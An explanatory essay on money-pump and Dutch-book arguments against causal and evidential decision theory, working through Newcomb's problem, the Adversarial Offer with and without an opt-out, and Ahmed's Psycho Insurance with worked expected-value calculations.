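# Money pumps against causal and evidential decision theorists

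## Newcomb's problem, two ways to compute expected value, and what a money pump is

A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent who receives it, that together leave the agent worse off than declining them all. For a century, philosophers and economists have used money pumps and similar series of offers to argue that certain preferences and beliefs are irrational, on the grounds that anyone who holds them could be led to give away money for nothing. The older examples exploit people whose preferences are circular or whose probabilities do not add up correctly. Later examples target causal and evidential decision theory, two rival theories of rational choice. They add a predictor, who forecasts the agent's choice in advance with better than chance accuracy, and whose forecast helps determine the payoffs.

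Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that it would be the best news to learn one had performed. The two theories usually recommend the same act. For example, studying for an exam makes a student more likely to pass, and learning that she has studied is also good news about her result. The theories differ when an act is a sign of something good that it does not help cause.

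### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and also that the predictor correctly forecasts the choices of 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers.

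| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two standard principles. The dominance principle is to take an option if it does better whatever the state of the world. The expected-utility principle is to maximise expected utility, calculated with probabilities conditional on the act. Dominance favours taking both boxes, whereas the expected-utility principle, in this form, favours taking only one.

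*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists several details of the set-up that matter more than they seem to. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The agent then has ample time to think and may change her mind. She cares only about the money, in proportion to its amount, and she plays once, so she has no reputation with the predictor to protect.

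### Two expectations

Both theories multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. They disagree about which probability to use. Let K range over the circumstances that the act cannot influence. The philosopher David Lewis called these "dependency hypotheses": each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. In Newcomb's problem only two of them matter, a full opaque box and an empty one. Let u(A, K) be the value of doing A in circumstance K, here simply the dollars received. EDT ranks acts by

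V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

and CDT ranks them by

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K),

where each sum runs over all the K's. P(K | A) is the probability of K on the supposition that the agent does A, and P(K) is its probability with no such supposition. V(A) is the act's conditional expectation and U(A) its causal expectation. The letters follow Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in reaching the agent's goals. Causal decision theorists have written U in several ways, some of them in terms of what would happen if the agent were to do A. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows that the main versions agree in a wide range of cases, and Newcomb's problem is an easy one for all of them.

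With a 90% predictor, the conditional expectations are:

- V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT favours one-boxing by $799,000. For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full:

- U(one box) = p × $1,000,000
- U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The second figure exceeds the first by $1,000 for every value of p. The table shows this without any probabilities, since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. The money is already either in the box or absent, and leaving the $1,000 behind does not change that.

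Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that trying to settle the matter by calling $900,000 and $101,000 the "expected returns" assumes what is in dispute. An expected return in that sense is a conditional expectation, and causal decision theorists deny that conditional expectations are the right guide to action.

The conflict also arises with less accurate predictors. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever R × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which holds for any R above 0.5005. Gallow's review of an essay collection, *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, uses a predictor who is right 60% of the time. Neal argues that someone could build a modest predictor like this today from statistical patterns in how people choose, and that two-boxing is then the right choice. Neal thinks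 near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts. An agent who might be that simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because her choice may determine whether the predictor fills it.

The two formulas agree whenever P(K | A) equals P(K), meaning that the act provides no evidence about the circumstances. José Luis Bermúdez, one of the contributors Gallow discusses, thinks this happens in realistic cases, because an agent who has gathered all the readily available information about the forecast learns nothing more about it from her own choice. EDT then favours two-boxing too.

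### The classic money pump

Money pumps were first used against a simpler fault, cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published example, from 1955. An academic can have a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the higher rank. She starts with a contract for A. She bribes the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She is back at A and $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

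The argument works only if she is willing to pay something for each swap. If she prefers C to A, there should be some amount, perhaps tiny, that she would pay to swap A for C. Gustafsson makes this an explicit premise, since otherwise she could escape by refusing ever to pay. Circular preferences are less odd than they look. Gustafsson also describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. The drinker prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same, and the sweeter cup when they taste different, and so prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

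### Dutch books

The same kind of argument applies to beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose her money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that a cunning bettor could make such a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. Rabinowicz gives an example in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, adapted here to dollars. Suppose that two horses cannot both win, and that an agent gives each a probability of 1/2 but gives only 3/4 to one or the other winning. A bookie sells her a bet on each horse for $50 that pays $100 if that horse wins. He also buys from her, for $75, a bet that pays him $100 if either horse wins. Every price matches her own probabilities. She has paid $100 and received $75. If one of the horses wins, she collects $100 on that horse and owes the bookie $100 on the bet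 she sold him; if neither wins, nobody owes anything, so she loses $25 in every case.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a book of this kind exists for any betting rates that violate the probability laws. In 1955, two mathematicians independently proved a converse result, that rates obeying those laws are safe from a sure loss, given suitable limits on the bets allowed. The converse matters because if people faced a sure loss whatever their rates, that loss would give them no reason to change their beliefs.

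A diachronic Dutch book spreads the bets over several moments of choice. In Rabinowicz's example the agent fears that she will become too sceptical about some proposition A. Let E be the proposition that tomorrow her probability for A will be at most 1/2. Today she gives E a probability of 1/5, and gives A a probability of 3/4 on the supposition that E is true. The bookie makes three offers:

- Today he sells her a bet on E that costs $1 and pays $5.
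- Today he also sells her a bet on A that costs $15 and pays $20, with the price refunded if E turns out false.
- Tomorrow, if E is true, he offers her $10 for a bet on A that pays him $20.

Each offer is fair or better by her probabilities at the time. If E is false, she loses her $1 and gets the $15 back. If E is true, she makes $4 on the bet on E but loses $5 because she has in effect bought a bet on A for $15 and sold it for $10. Either way, she loses $1 overall.

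### Foresight, and three kinds of agent

An obvious reply to the dean and bookie examples is that the agent can foresee the later offers, and so has no reason to pay for a swap that begins a series leading back to where they started. Drawing the dean's offers as a decision tree helps show how well this reply works. For simplicity, only the last swap now costs money.

```
Swap A for C?
 |-- no:  keep A
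 |-- yes: Swap C for B?
           |-- no:  keep C
           |-- yes: Swap B for A, and pay $20?
                     |-- no:  keep B
                     |-- yes: hold A, less $20
```

A myopic agent judges each offer as if it were the only one she would ever get. She prefers C to A, B to C, and A minus $20 to B, so she accepts all three trades and pays $20 for the contract she already had.

A sophisticated agent forecasts her own later choices and takes them as given when choosing now. The usual method is backward induction, which starts from the end of the tree. If she held B, she would pay to get A back. Trading C for B would therefore leave her with A less $20, and she prefers C. Knowing that she would stop at C, she accepts the opening swap, declines the next one, and finishes with C at no cost. Foresight also stops the pump if she starts with C and faces only the last two offers,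 because she refuses the first of them.

A resolute agent follows her earlier plan even when she would now prefer to do something else. Suppose she plans at the start to end up with B. She makes two free swaps, gets B, and then refuses the dean's offer, although by then she would rather pay $20 and have A. An agent who made the same plan but lacked the resolve to keep it would pay at the last step. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice and takes as a principle that what is rational at a point in a decision tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

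Foresight does not always help, however. Gustafsson describes a second arrangement, the "Upfront Money Pump", in which the agent again holds A and hears three offers in turn, each made only if she has declined the one before:

- pay $20 and keep A, with no further offers;
- swap A for B;
- swap A for C.

A myopic agent would decline to pay $20 for nothing. The sophisticated agent pays because she looks ahead and reasons backward from the last offer. If she were offered the swap for C, she would take it, since she prefers C to A. Declining B would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Declining to pay would therefore leave her with B, and she prefers A less $20 to B. So she pays $20 at once to keep A, which she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

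Some versions of the pump assume that she should trust her later rationality even after she has made an irrational choice, which is open to doubt. This version doesn't need that assumption, because the choice that backward induction picks out ends the game. Suppose that she could refuse B and reach the offer of C without having chosen irrationally. She would then still be rational and would take C, so refusing B would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning, applied one step earlier, shows that refusing to pay the $20 was also a mistake. A resolute agent who had settled on keeping A could refuse all three offers, and so could an agent capable of binding, that is, of fixing her later choice in advance.

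The diachronic Dutch book still works, in a similar way, against an agent who foresees the whole scheme. She might refuse today's bets so that tomorrow's offer never arrives. Rabinowicz, following Brian Skyrms, answers with a persistent bookie, who will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today and who adds a small bonus to every bet. Refusing today's bets then doesn't protect her and loses her two bonuses. So she accepts them, accepts tomorrow's offer too if it comes, and knowingly takes a certain loss, provided that the bonuses total less than the $1.

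### The rules of a fair pump

People can lose money to sharper or better-informed traders without having incoherent preferences, so money pump arguments usually restrict what the bookie may do. The agent must know the whole series of offers in advance and be free to decline them all and keep what she had. The bookie may not rely on anything the agent does not know, since, as Gustafsson says, losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson also holds the agent's preferences constant. Whether exploitability under these rules is a fair test of a theory is a separate question.

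The agent's freedom to decline is an important part of a money pump. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that no decision theory can make its followers the richest in every problem, because somebody could always set up a problem that pays people for following a rival theory. But such a problem does not provide a general way to make an agent give up money that she was free to keep.

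A predictor seems to break the rule about knowledge, because a seller who has forecast the buyer's choice and filled the boxes accordingly knows what is in them, and the buyer does not. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed. The seller never looks inside, so buyer and seller know the same things about the contents. They add that a sure loss makes a more convincing case than a loss on average, because causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to take the average.

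By these rules, Newcomb's problem is not a money pump, because a two-boxer leaves with at least $1,000 and would have left with nothing had she declined to play. She gets $799,000 less on average than a one-boxer if the predictor is 90% accurate, but she doesn't lose any money she already had.

Charging a causal decision theorist to play does not turn the problem into a money pump either. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that she may realise that the opaque box will be empty, and would then refuse to pay more than $1,000 to enter. That limit assumes a predictor who is almost never wrong. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she still expects to take both boxes, so she values the game in advance at 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. She plays only if the fee is lower than that, so she expects to gain. She can make this calculation, as an evidential decision theorist would, because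 CDT ignores the correlation between act and circumstances only for the choice at hand, as Gallow explains in the review. Before she enters, her later choice is one more uncertain event, and she takes its correlation with the forecast into account.

A money pump against CDT therefore requires a different problem, one in which the causal decision theorist pays to play at a loss when she could have declined. Oesterheld and Conitzer think such a problem would also be harder to dismiss. Hardly anyone expects to meet a predictor who gives away millions, so a bad choice in Newcomb's problem costs almost nothing in practice. But a predictor who could take money from causal decision theorists would have a reason to seek them out.

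## How a seller who predicts the buyer profits from a causal decision theorist

A causal decision theorist can lose money she could have kept if an act looks profitable when she holds the circumstances fixed, but choosing it is strong evidence that the circumstances make it a mistake. Philosophers studied problems of this kind for decades before anyone showed how to make money from one.

### Predictors who work against the agent

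*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) takes the best-known example, *Death in Damascus*, from an old story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that the man dies only if the book names the city he is in. Whichever city he chooses, his choice is strong evidence that he would have been safer in the other.

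In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 to the man and that fleeing costs him $1,000. Let p be his probability that the book lists Damascus. Under CDT, he should flee if p × $1,000,000 − $1,000 is more than (1 − p) × $1,000,000, which is true whenever p is above 0.5005. Expecting to make either choice therefore leads him to prefer the other. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that Death predicts perfectly, and conclude that he should stay and save the $1,000, since he will die either way. If he follows CDT, he may spend it, but only if p is above 0.5005 when he decides.

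Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a problem in which the agent's beliefs make no such difference. An agent may take an envelope that contains $40, or one of two closed boxes that contain $100 between them. Yesterday a reliable predictor called the Frustrater forecast her choice. If the forecast was one of the boxes, the Frustrater put the $100 in the other. If it was the envelope, the Frustrater put $50 in each box. Because the boxes always contain $100 between them, their causal expectations add up to $100, so at least one box has a causal expectation of $50 or more, whatever the agent believes about the forecast. Under CDT, she should therefore take a box rather than the envelope, and she will usually find it empty because the Frustrater usually forecasts her choice correctly.

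She has passed up $40 but has not paid anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer's problem has a similar structure, except that the safe option is to walk away and the boxes cost money.

### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy at most one, and he cares only about how much money he makes on average. Yesterday the seller forecast his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her forecast is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no source of randomness that she cannot predict. His net gain in each case is as follows.

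| | Forecast: B1 | Forecast: B2 | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

No row is better than another in every column, so the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no counterpart here. CDT has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller forecast B1, B2 and neither. They add up to 1. B1 contains money unless the forecast was B1, so the probability that it does is p0 + p2. For B2 it is p0 + p1. Adding the two gives

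P(money in B1) + P(money in B2) = 2p0 + p1 + p2 = 1 + p0.

This sum is at least 1, so the two probabilities cannot both be below 1/2. At least one box therefore contains money with probability 1/2 or more, and the causal expectation of buying that box is at least

1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Suppose the buyer gives probability 0.5 to the forecast being B1, 0.4 to B2 and 0.1 to neither. Then B1 is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to him and B2 is worth 0.6 × $3 − $1 = $0.80. Declining is worth $0, so as a causal decision theorist he buys B2. With other probabilities he might buy B1, but he would not decline under any probabilities.

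EDT uses the probability that a box contains money given that he buys it. If he buys B1, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw this and left it empty. There is a 25% chance that she forecast something else, and whichever mistake she made, B1 contains $3. So

V(buy B1) = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

The figure for B2 is the same, and declining is worth $0, so under EDT he should decline. EDT's figure is also closer than CDT's to what buyers get on average. If 100 causal decision theorists each buy a box, the seller collects $100. About 75 of the boxes are empty and 25 contain $3, so she pays out about $75 and keeps about $25.

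Someone can consistently reject CDT's advice here and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells, for example, defend taking both boxes but think that a rational agent takes the envelope from the Frustrater.

### Why the buyer regrets every choice

Once the buyer has paid his dollar, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, because he now knows that he bought it. The expected value of its contents is $0.75. He could have worked this out in advance, but he followed CDT and ignored the connection between his choice and the contents when choosing.

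His valuations also change if he becomes confident of his choice before he makes it. Suppose that when the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have made either of the two possible mistakes. The causal expectations are then:

| The buyer is sure that he will | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0 |
| buy B2 | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
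| decline | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |

A buyer who is sure he will take B1 prefers B2, and one who is sure he will take B2 prefers B1. A buyer who is sure he will decline thinks both boxes are probably full, because the seller fills both when she expects no sale, so he prefers to buy one. An option is ratifiable if the buyer still prefers it once he is sure he will choose it, so none of the three is ratifiable.

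The causal decision theorist can use the last row to reply that an evidential decision theorist who walks away has usually left two full boxes behind, and could have made $2 by buying either of them. This is true, and it resembles the complaint that a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem leaves $1,000 behind. But people who buy a box rarely face two full ones. The causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem can also say that she took all the available money, which the buyer here can't say because he has usually paid for the empty box and left the full one.

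### How accurate the seller must be

A causal decision theorist might doubt that anyone could predict his choice 75% of the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller needs hardly any skill. She knows that a buyer who follows CDT will take one of the two boxes, so she only has to predict which, and a random guess would be right half the time. Suppose she is right slightly more often, with probability 1/2 + e. She puts a prize of M dollars in the box she expects him to leave. The scheme works only if M meets two conditions.

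- The buyer must want a box. He knows that exactly one of the two contains the prize, so his probabilities for them add up to 1 and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box has a causal expectation of at least M/2 − 1 dollars, which is positive if M is more than 2.
- The seller must pay out less than the $1 she charges. She pays out M only when her forecast is wrong, which has probability 1/2 − e. So (1/2 − e) × M must be less than 1, which means that M must be less than 2/(1 − 2e).

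If e is greater than zero, 2/(1 − 2e) is greater than 2, so there is always a prize that meets both conditions. A seller who is right 55% of the time has e = 0.05, so her prize must be between $2 and $2/0.9, or about $2.22. If she chooses $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least $0.05 from one of the boxes. On average, the seller pays out 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 and makes $0.055 per sale.

| Seller's accuracy | Prize must be between | Seller's average profit per $1 box is at most |
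|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $2.00 and $2.04 | $0.02 |
| 0.55 | $2.00 and $2.22 | $0.10 |
| 0.75 | $2.00 and $4.00 | $0.50 |
| 0.90 | $2.00 and $10.00 | $0.80 |

The profit comes close to its maximum, 2e dollars, when the prize is barely above $2. The profit also grows with the price. A seller with 55% accuracy who charges $1,000 for a box and offers a prize of $2,100 makes an average of $55 per sale.

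So a buyer who follows CDT is safe from such sellers only if his choice of box is completely unpredictable. Few people are that unpredictable, and some programs already win more often than they lose against people at rock-paper-scissors.

Similar problems can arise without anyone making a forecast. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can go home by ferry or by either of two highways. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower, but she doesn't know which is which. She believes other commuters think as she does, so if she decides on one highway, she should expect the other to be the fast one that day.

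Neal raises a more serious doubt. A buyer who keeps updating his beliefs as he leans one way or the other will keep changing his mind, since whichever box he is about to choose looks like the wrong one. His final choice may depend on exactly when he runs out of time, and nobody could predict it without simulating his thoughts in detail. Neal argues that this happens in a related two-stage problem, and leaves open whether it also happens in the Adversarial Offer. If it does, e is zero and the seller makes nothing from buyers who deliberate in this way. But CDT as usually stated also allows a buyer to stick with his initial probabilities and buy the box with the higher expected value. If he is indifferent, he may choose by a rule such as alphabetical order. A seller who knows his habits has a good chance of predicting his choice.

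### Why selling a reversal fails

The Adversarial Offer costs the buyer $0.25 on average, but it is not yet a sure loss, because a quarter of buyers come out $2 ahead. If the seller never made a mistake, every buyer would pay $1 for an empty box, and the loss would be sure. With a fallible seller, making the loss sure requires another step.

The seller can profit from the buyer's regret. After the sale, he offers to take the box back and refund the buyer's $1, less a $0.10 fee. The buyer now values the box at $0.75, so he accepts $0.90 for it and loses $0.10 whatever was in the box. Any fee below $0.25 would work, provided that the buyer did not expect the second offer.

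In a fair money pump, the buyer must know about the second offer in advance. A sophisticated buyer therefore reasons backward from it. He sees that whichever box he buys, he will want to return it and will end up $0.10 poorer. Declining to buy costs him nothing, so he declines, and the seller makes nothing. If he had expected only the Adversarial Offer, he would have bought a box and lost $0.25 on average.

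The buyer escapes because he is free to buy nothing. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses a problem of Gallow's in which the agent lacks that freedom and must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box, with A following C. A predictor has forecast which box she will end up with. The predicted box contains nothing, the box after it contains $100, and the box before it contains a bill for $100.

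Suppose she has taken A. If the forecast is that she will keep it, A is empty and B contains $100. If the forecast is that she will swap, B is empty and A contains the bill. In both cases B is worth $100 more than A, so by CDT she should pay $60 to swap. Gallow gives the general figures in a comment on another of Schwarz's posts, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. If x is her probability that she will keep her box, keeping it is worth 100x − 100 dollars and swapping is worth 100x − 60, so swapping is better by $40 for every x. If the forecast is correct, she pays $60 and ends up with an empty box.

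Foresight doesn't help her, because the same thing would happen if she started with B or C. An evidential decision theorist would keep her first box and break even. Schwarz thinks the set-up is biased against causal decision theorists, much as Newcomb's problem is. The predictor leaves the first box empty for people who will keep it and puts a bill in it for people who will swap. Unlike the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of a sure loss, the agent also has no way to guarantee that she loses nothing, since an inaccurate forecast could leave her with the bill even if she never swaps.

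### Paying to avoid Tuesday's offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the extra offer comes before the Adversarial Offer instead of after it. On Sunday, the seller makes her prediction and fills the boxes. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. If he declines, she offers him the boxes on Tuesday on the usual terms. He knows all of this on Monday, but he cannot commit then to what he will do on Tuesday.

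```
Monday: pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer?
 |-- yes: lose $0.20 for certain
 |-- no:  Tuesday: buy a box for $1?
           |-- yes: lose $0.25 on average
           |-- no:  lose nothing
```

If the buyer gets to Tuesday, he will use CDT to choose. One of the boxes will then have a causal expectation of at least $0.50, so he will buy it. On Monday he can foresee that he will buy a box, although he may not yet know which one.

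Because the purchase is still a later choice, CDT lets him treat it as evidence about the forecast, just as it did for the agent deciding whether to pay to enter Newcomb's problem. Whichever box he buys will be empty with probability 0.75, so the purchase will bring him

0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25.

An outside observer would give the same figure. The two causal expectations on Monday are therefore:

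- U(pay) = −$0.20
- U(refuse) = −$0.25

He pays. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing, and he knew this from the start.

Any fee below $0.25 would have worked. With a less accurate seller, the limit is the buyer's expected loss on Tuesday. For the seller who is right 55% of the time and offers a prize of $2.10, the limit is 5.5 cents, so the buyer would pay 5 cents on Monday. A seller who predicts only slightly better than chance can therefore make the buyer certain to lose money.

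The seller does not try to predict what the buyer will do on Monday. If the buyer pays to opt out of Tuesday's offer, he loses the fee whatever the boxes contain. Sunday's forecast matters only because it makes him afraid of that offer. The seller would prefer him not to opt out, since a sale on Tuesday earns her $0.25 on average and the opt-out earns her only $0.20.

The pump resembles Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays at the start because she foresees the trades she would otherwise make. The buyer here does not have cyclic preferences, since he only wants more money.

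### Which day is to blame

Oesterheld and Conitzer trace the buyer's mistake to Tuesday, not to Monday, when he hands over $0.20 for nothing. If he follows EDT on Monday but knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday, he expects to lose $0.25 by refusing to pay, so he pays, just as he would if he followed CDT on both days. If he instead follows CDT on Monday and expects to follow EDT on Tuesday, he foresees that he will decline the boxes. Refusing on Monday is then worth $0, so he keeps his $0.20. Whichever theory he follows on Monday, he pays because he expects to use CDT on Tuesday.

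Spencer reaches a similar conclusion in *An argument against causal decision theory*, using a similar case called Two Rooms. An agent who enters the first room receives $35. If she enters the second, she faces the Frustrater and could take the envelope containing $40, but she knows that she follows CDT and would take one of the boxes instead. If the Frustrater is almost always right, she expects to get about $0 in the second room, so she chooses the first. She makes the same choice when the Frustrater is less reliable. In one of Spencer's examples, she has a 20% chance of picking the full box when one box has all the money, and she values the second room at $26.

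Spencer argues that a perfectly rational agent would never choose in this way. Such an agent would always rather face a choice in which some option is sure to pay a given sum than one in which every option pays less. Spencer calls this the Guaranteed Principle and applies it only to agents who expect to choose rationally, because someone who knew she would choose badly in the second room would be sensible to stay out of it. The causal decision theorist can therefore defend taking the $35 as a precaution against her own later choice, but then it is hard to maintain that this later choice, which CDT recommends, would have been rational.

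A causal decision theorist might answer that the best choice can depend on when it is evaluated. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, CDT recommends committing to take one box, and even paying for the chance to do so. Afterwards it recommends taking both. Most decision theorists do not count this against CDT, because she can no longer influence the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such change occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her forecast on Sunday, so the buyer cannot influence it on either day, and he learns nothing new about it overnight. The only difference is that on Tuesday he is making the choice that was still in the future on Monday.

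Schwarz, who defends a form of CDT, rejects the earlier step that the buyer should buy a box on Tuesday. He holds that an option is rational only if it still has the highest causal expectation when the agent chooses it. None of the three options meets that condition, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer can expect to make a profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is better than buying a box, but he also takes seriously the view that norms of rationality don't apply here. A buyer who expected to buy a box anyway would then have good reason to pay the $0.20, but the purchase he was paying to avoid would not have been rational under CDT.

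This reply removes CDT's recommendation to buy, but CDT still doesn't tell the buyer to decline. The proof that one of the boxes is worth at least $0.50 holds for any probabilities he might have when he chooses, even after long deliberation. So declining never has the highest causal expectation, although it is the only option on Tuesday that is sure to cost him nothing. To recommend declining, Schwarz has to appeal to intuition or to some further rule.

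### A seller who knows no more than the buyer

In the original version, the seller knows which boxes she has filled and the buyer does not. She loses this advantage if an outside predictor fills the boxes by the same rule and she sells them unopened.

Before and after the sale, the buyer and seller agree that whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, which makes it worth $0.75 to both. On Monday, both expect a sale on Tuesday to move $0.25 from him to her on average. They disagree only while he is choosing a box, when he sets aside the 25% figure and uses his unconditional probabilities. The seller need not be an evidential decision theorist to profit from this. Under CDT, she should also take into account the correlation between his choice and the forecast, because his choice is not her act.

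The predictor still knows something the buyer doesn't, but doesn't trade with him and follows a rule the buyer knew in advance. The contents of the boxes matter even less with the opt-out, because a buyer who pays the $0.20 gets neither box.

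## Betting on the predictor's accuracy after the choice is made

While a causal decision theorist is choosing, she ignores what her act would reveal about the prediction, but once she has acted, she treats the act as evidence of what was predicted. In the Adversarial Offer, this change comes too late to help the buyer. A bookie can also exploit it more directly, by letting the agent choose and then offering her a bet on whether the predictor foresaw the choice. Ahmed describes such a scheme in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length defence of EDT, and presents it as a diachronic Dutch book against CDT.

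### Psycho Insurance

An agent may press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs her $1 if a predictor forecast that she would press, and pays her $1 if the predictor forecast that she would not. Leaving the button alone costs nothing. Before she learns the forecast, she may also take a bet that pays her $0.50 if it was right and costs her $1.50 if it was wrong. She knows about both offers from the start and is highly confident in the predictor. Ahmed calls the case Psycho Insurance, which recalls a problem Andy Egan published in 2007, in which a button kills all psychopaths and only a psychopath would press it.

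She has four possible plans:

| | Forecast: press | Forecast: leave |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, then refuse the bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Leave, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Leave, then refuse the bet | $0 | $0 |

If she presses and then bets, she loses $0.50 whatever the forecast was. If the forecast was correct, she loses $1 on the button and wins $0.50 on the bet; if it was mistaken, she wins $1 on the button and loses $1.50 on the bet. She could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

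Let r be the agent's probability, after she has acted, that the forecast was right. The bet's expected value is r × $0.50 − (1 − r) × $1.50, which is positive whenever r is above 0.75. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should accept the bet in that case, since betting is not itself evidence of what the forecast was.

If she is a sophisticated agent, she foresees at the button that she will bet. Let q be her probability that the predictor forecast pressing. The causal expectations are then:

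- U(press) = −$0.50
- U(leave) = (1 − q) × $0.50 − q × $1.50

Pressing is better whenever q is above 1/2. If q is 0.7, leaving the button alone is worth −$0.90, so she presses, bets, and loses $0.50 for certain. Under EDT, she would leave the button alone, because with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, leaving it and then betting has a conditional expectation of 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1.50 = $0.30, compared with −$0.50 for pressing and then betting.

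Without the bet, pressing the button would be worth (1 − q) × $1 − q × $1 and leaving it alone would be worth $0, so she would want to press only if q were below 1/2. The more strongly she expected to press, the less she would want to. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, calls such a decision self-undermining. With the bet to come, expecting to press makes pressing look better, and Gallow calls this kind of decision self-reinforcing. The Adversarial Offer is also self-undermining, which is why the buyer there regrets whatever he does. An agent who has pressed the button in Psycho Insurance does not regret it, because she thinks she would have lost $1.50 by leaving it alone.

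### The same choices without a loss

If q starts below 1/2, the causal decision theorist does not press the button, takes the bet, and makes money on average. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes this case, in which the agent foresees the bet and does not press. The objection here is that pressing and refusing the bet would have paid her $0.50 more, whatever the forecast was. Whether q starts above or below 1/2, another pair of choices would certainly have paid her more, but she takes a sure loss only if q starts above 1/2.

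Ahmed used this pattern in an earlier example, Newcomb Insurance, which forces no one to lose money. It starts like Newcomb's problem, but the transparent box is empty, and the predictor puts $100 in the opaque box only if it forecasts one-boxing. Before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

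| | Forecast: both boxes | Forecast: one box |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | −$25 | $175 |
| One box, bet "right" | −$75 | $125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |

Subtracting $75 from every figure and dividing by 100 gives the table for Psycho Insurance. Two-boxing corresponds to pressing, and betting on "wrong" corresponds to refusing to bet. A causal decision theorist therefore faces the same decision in both cases. An agent who takes both boxes and bets "right" is certain to leave with $25, while an agent who makes the matching choices in Psycho Insurance loses $0.50.

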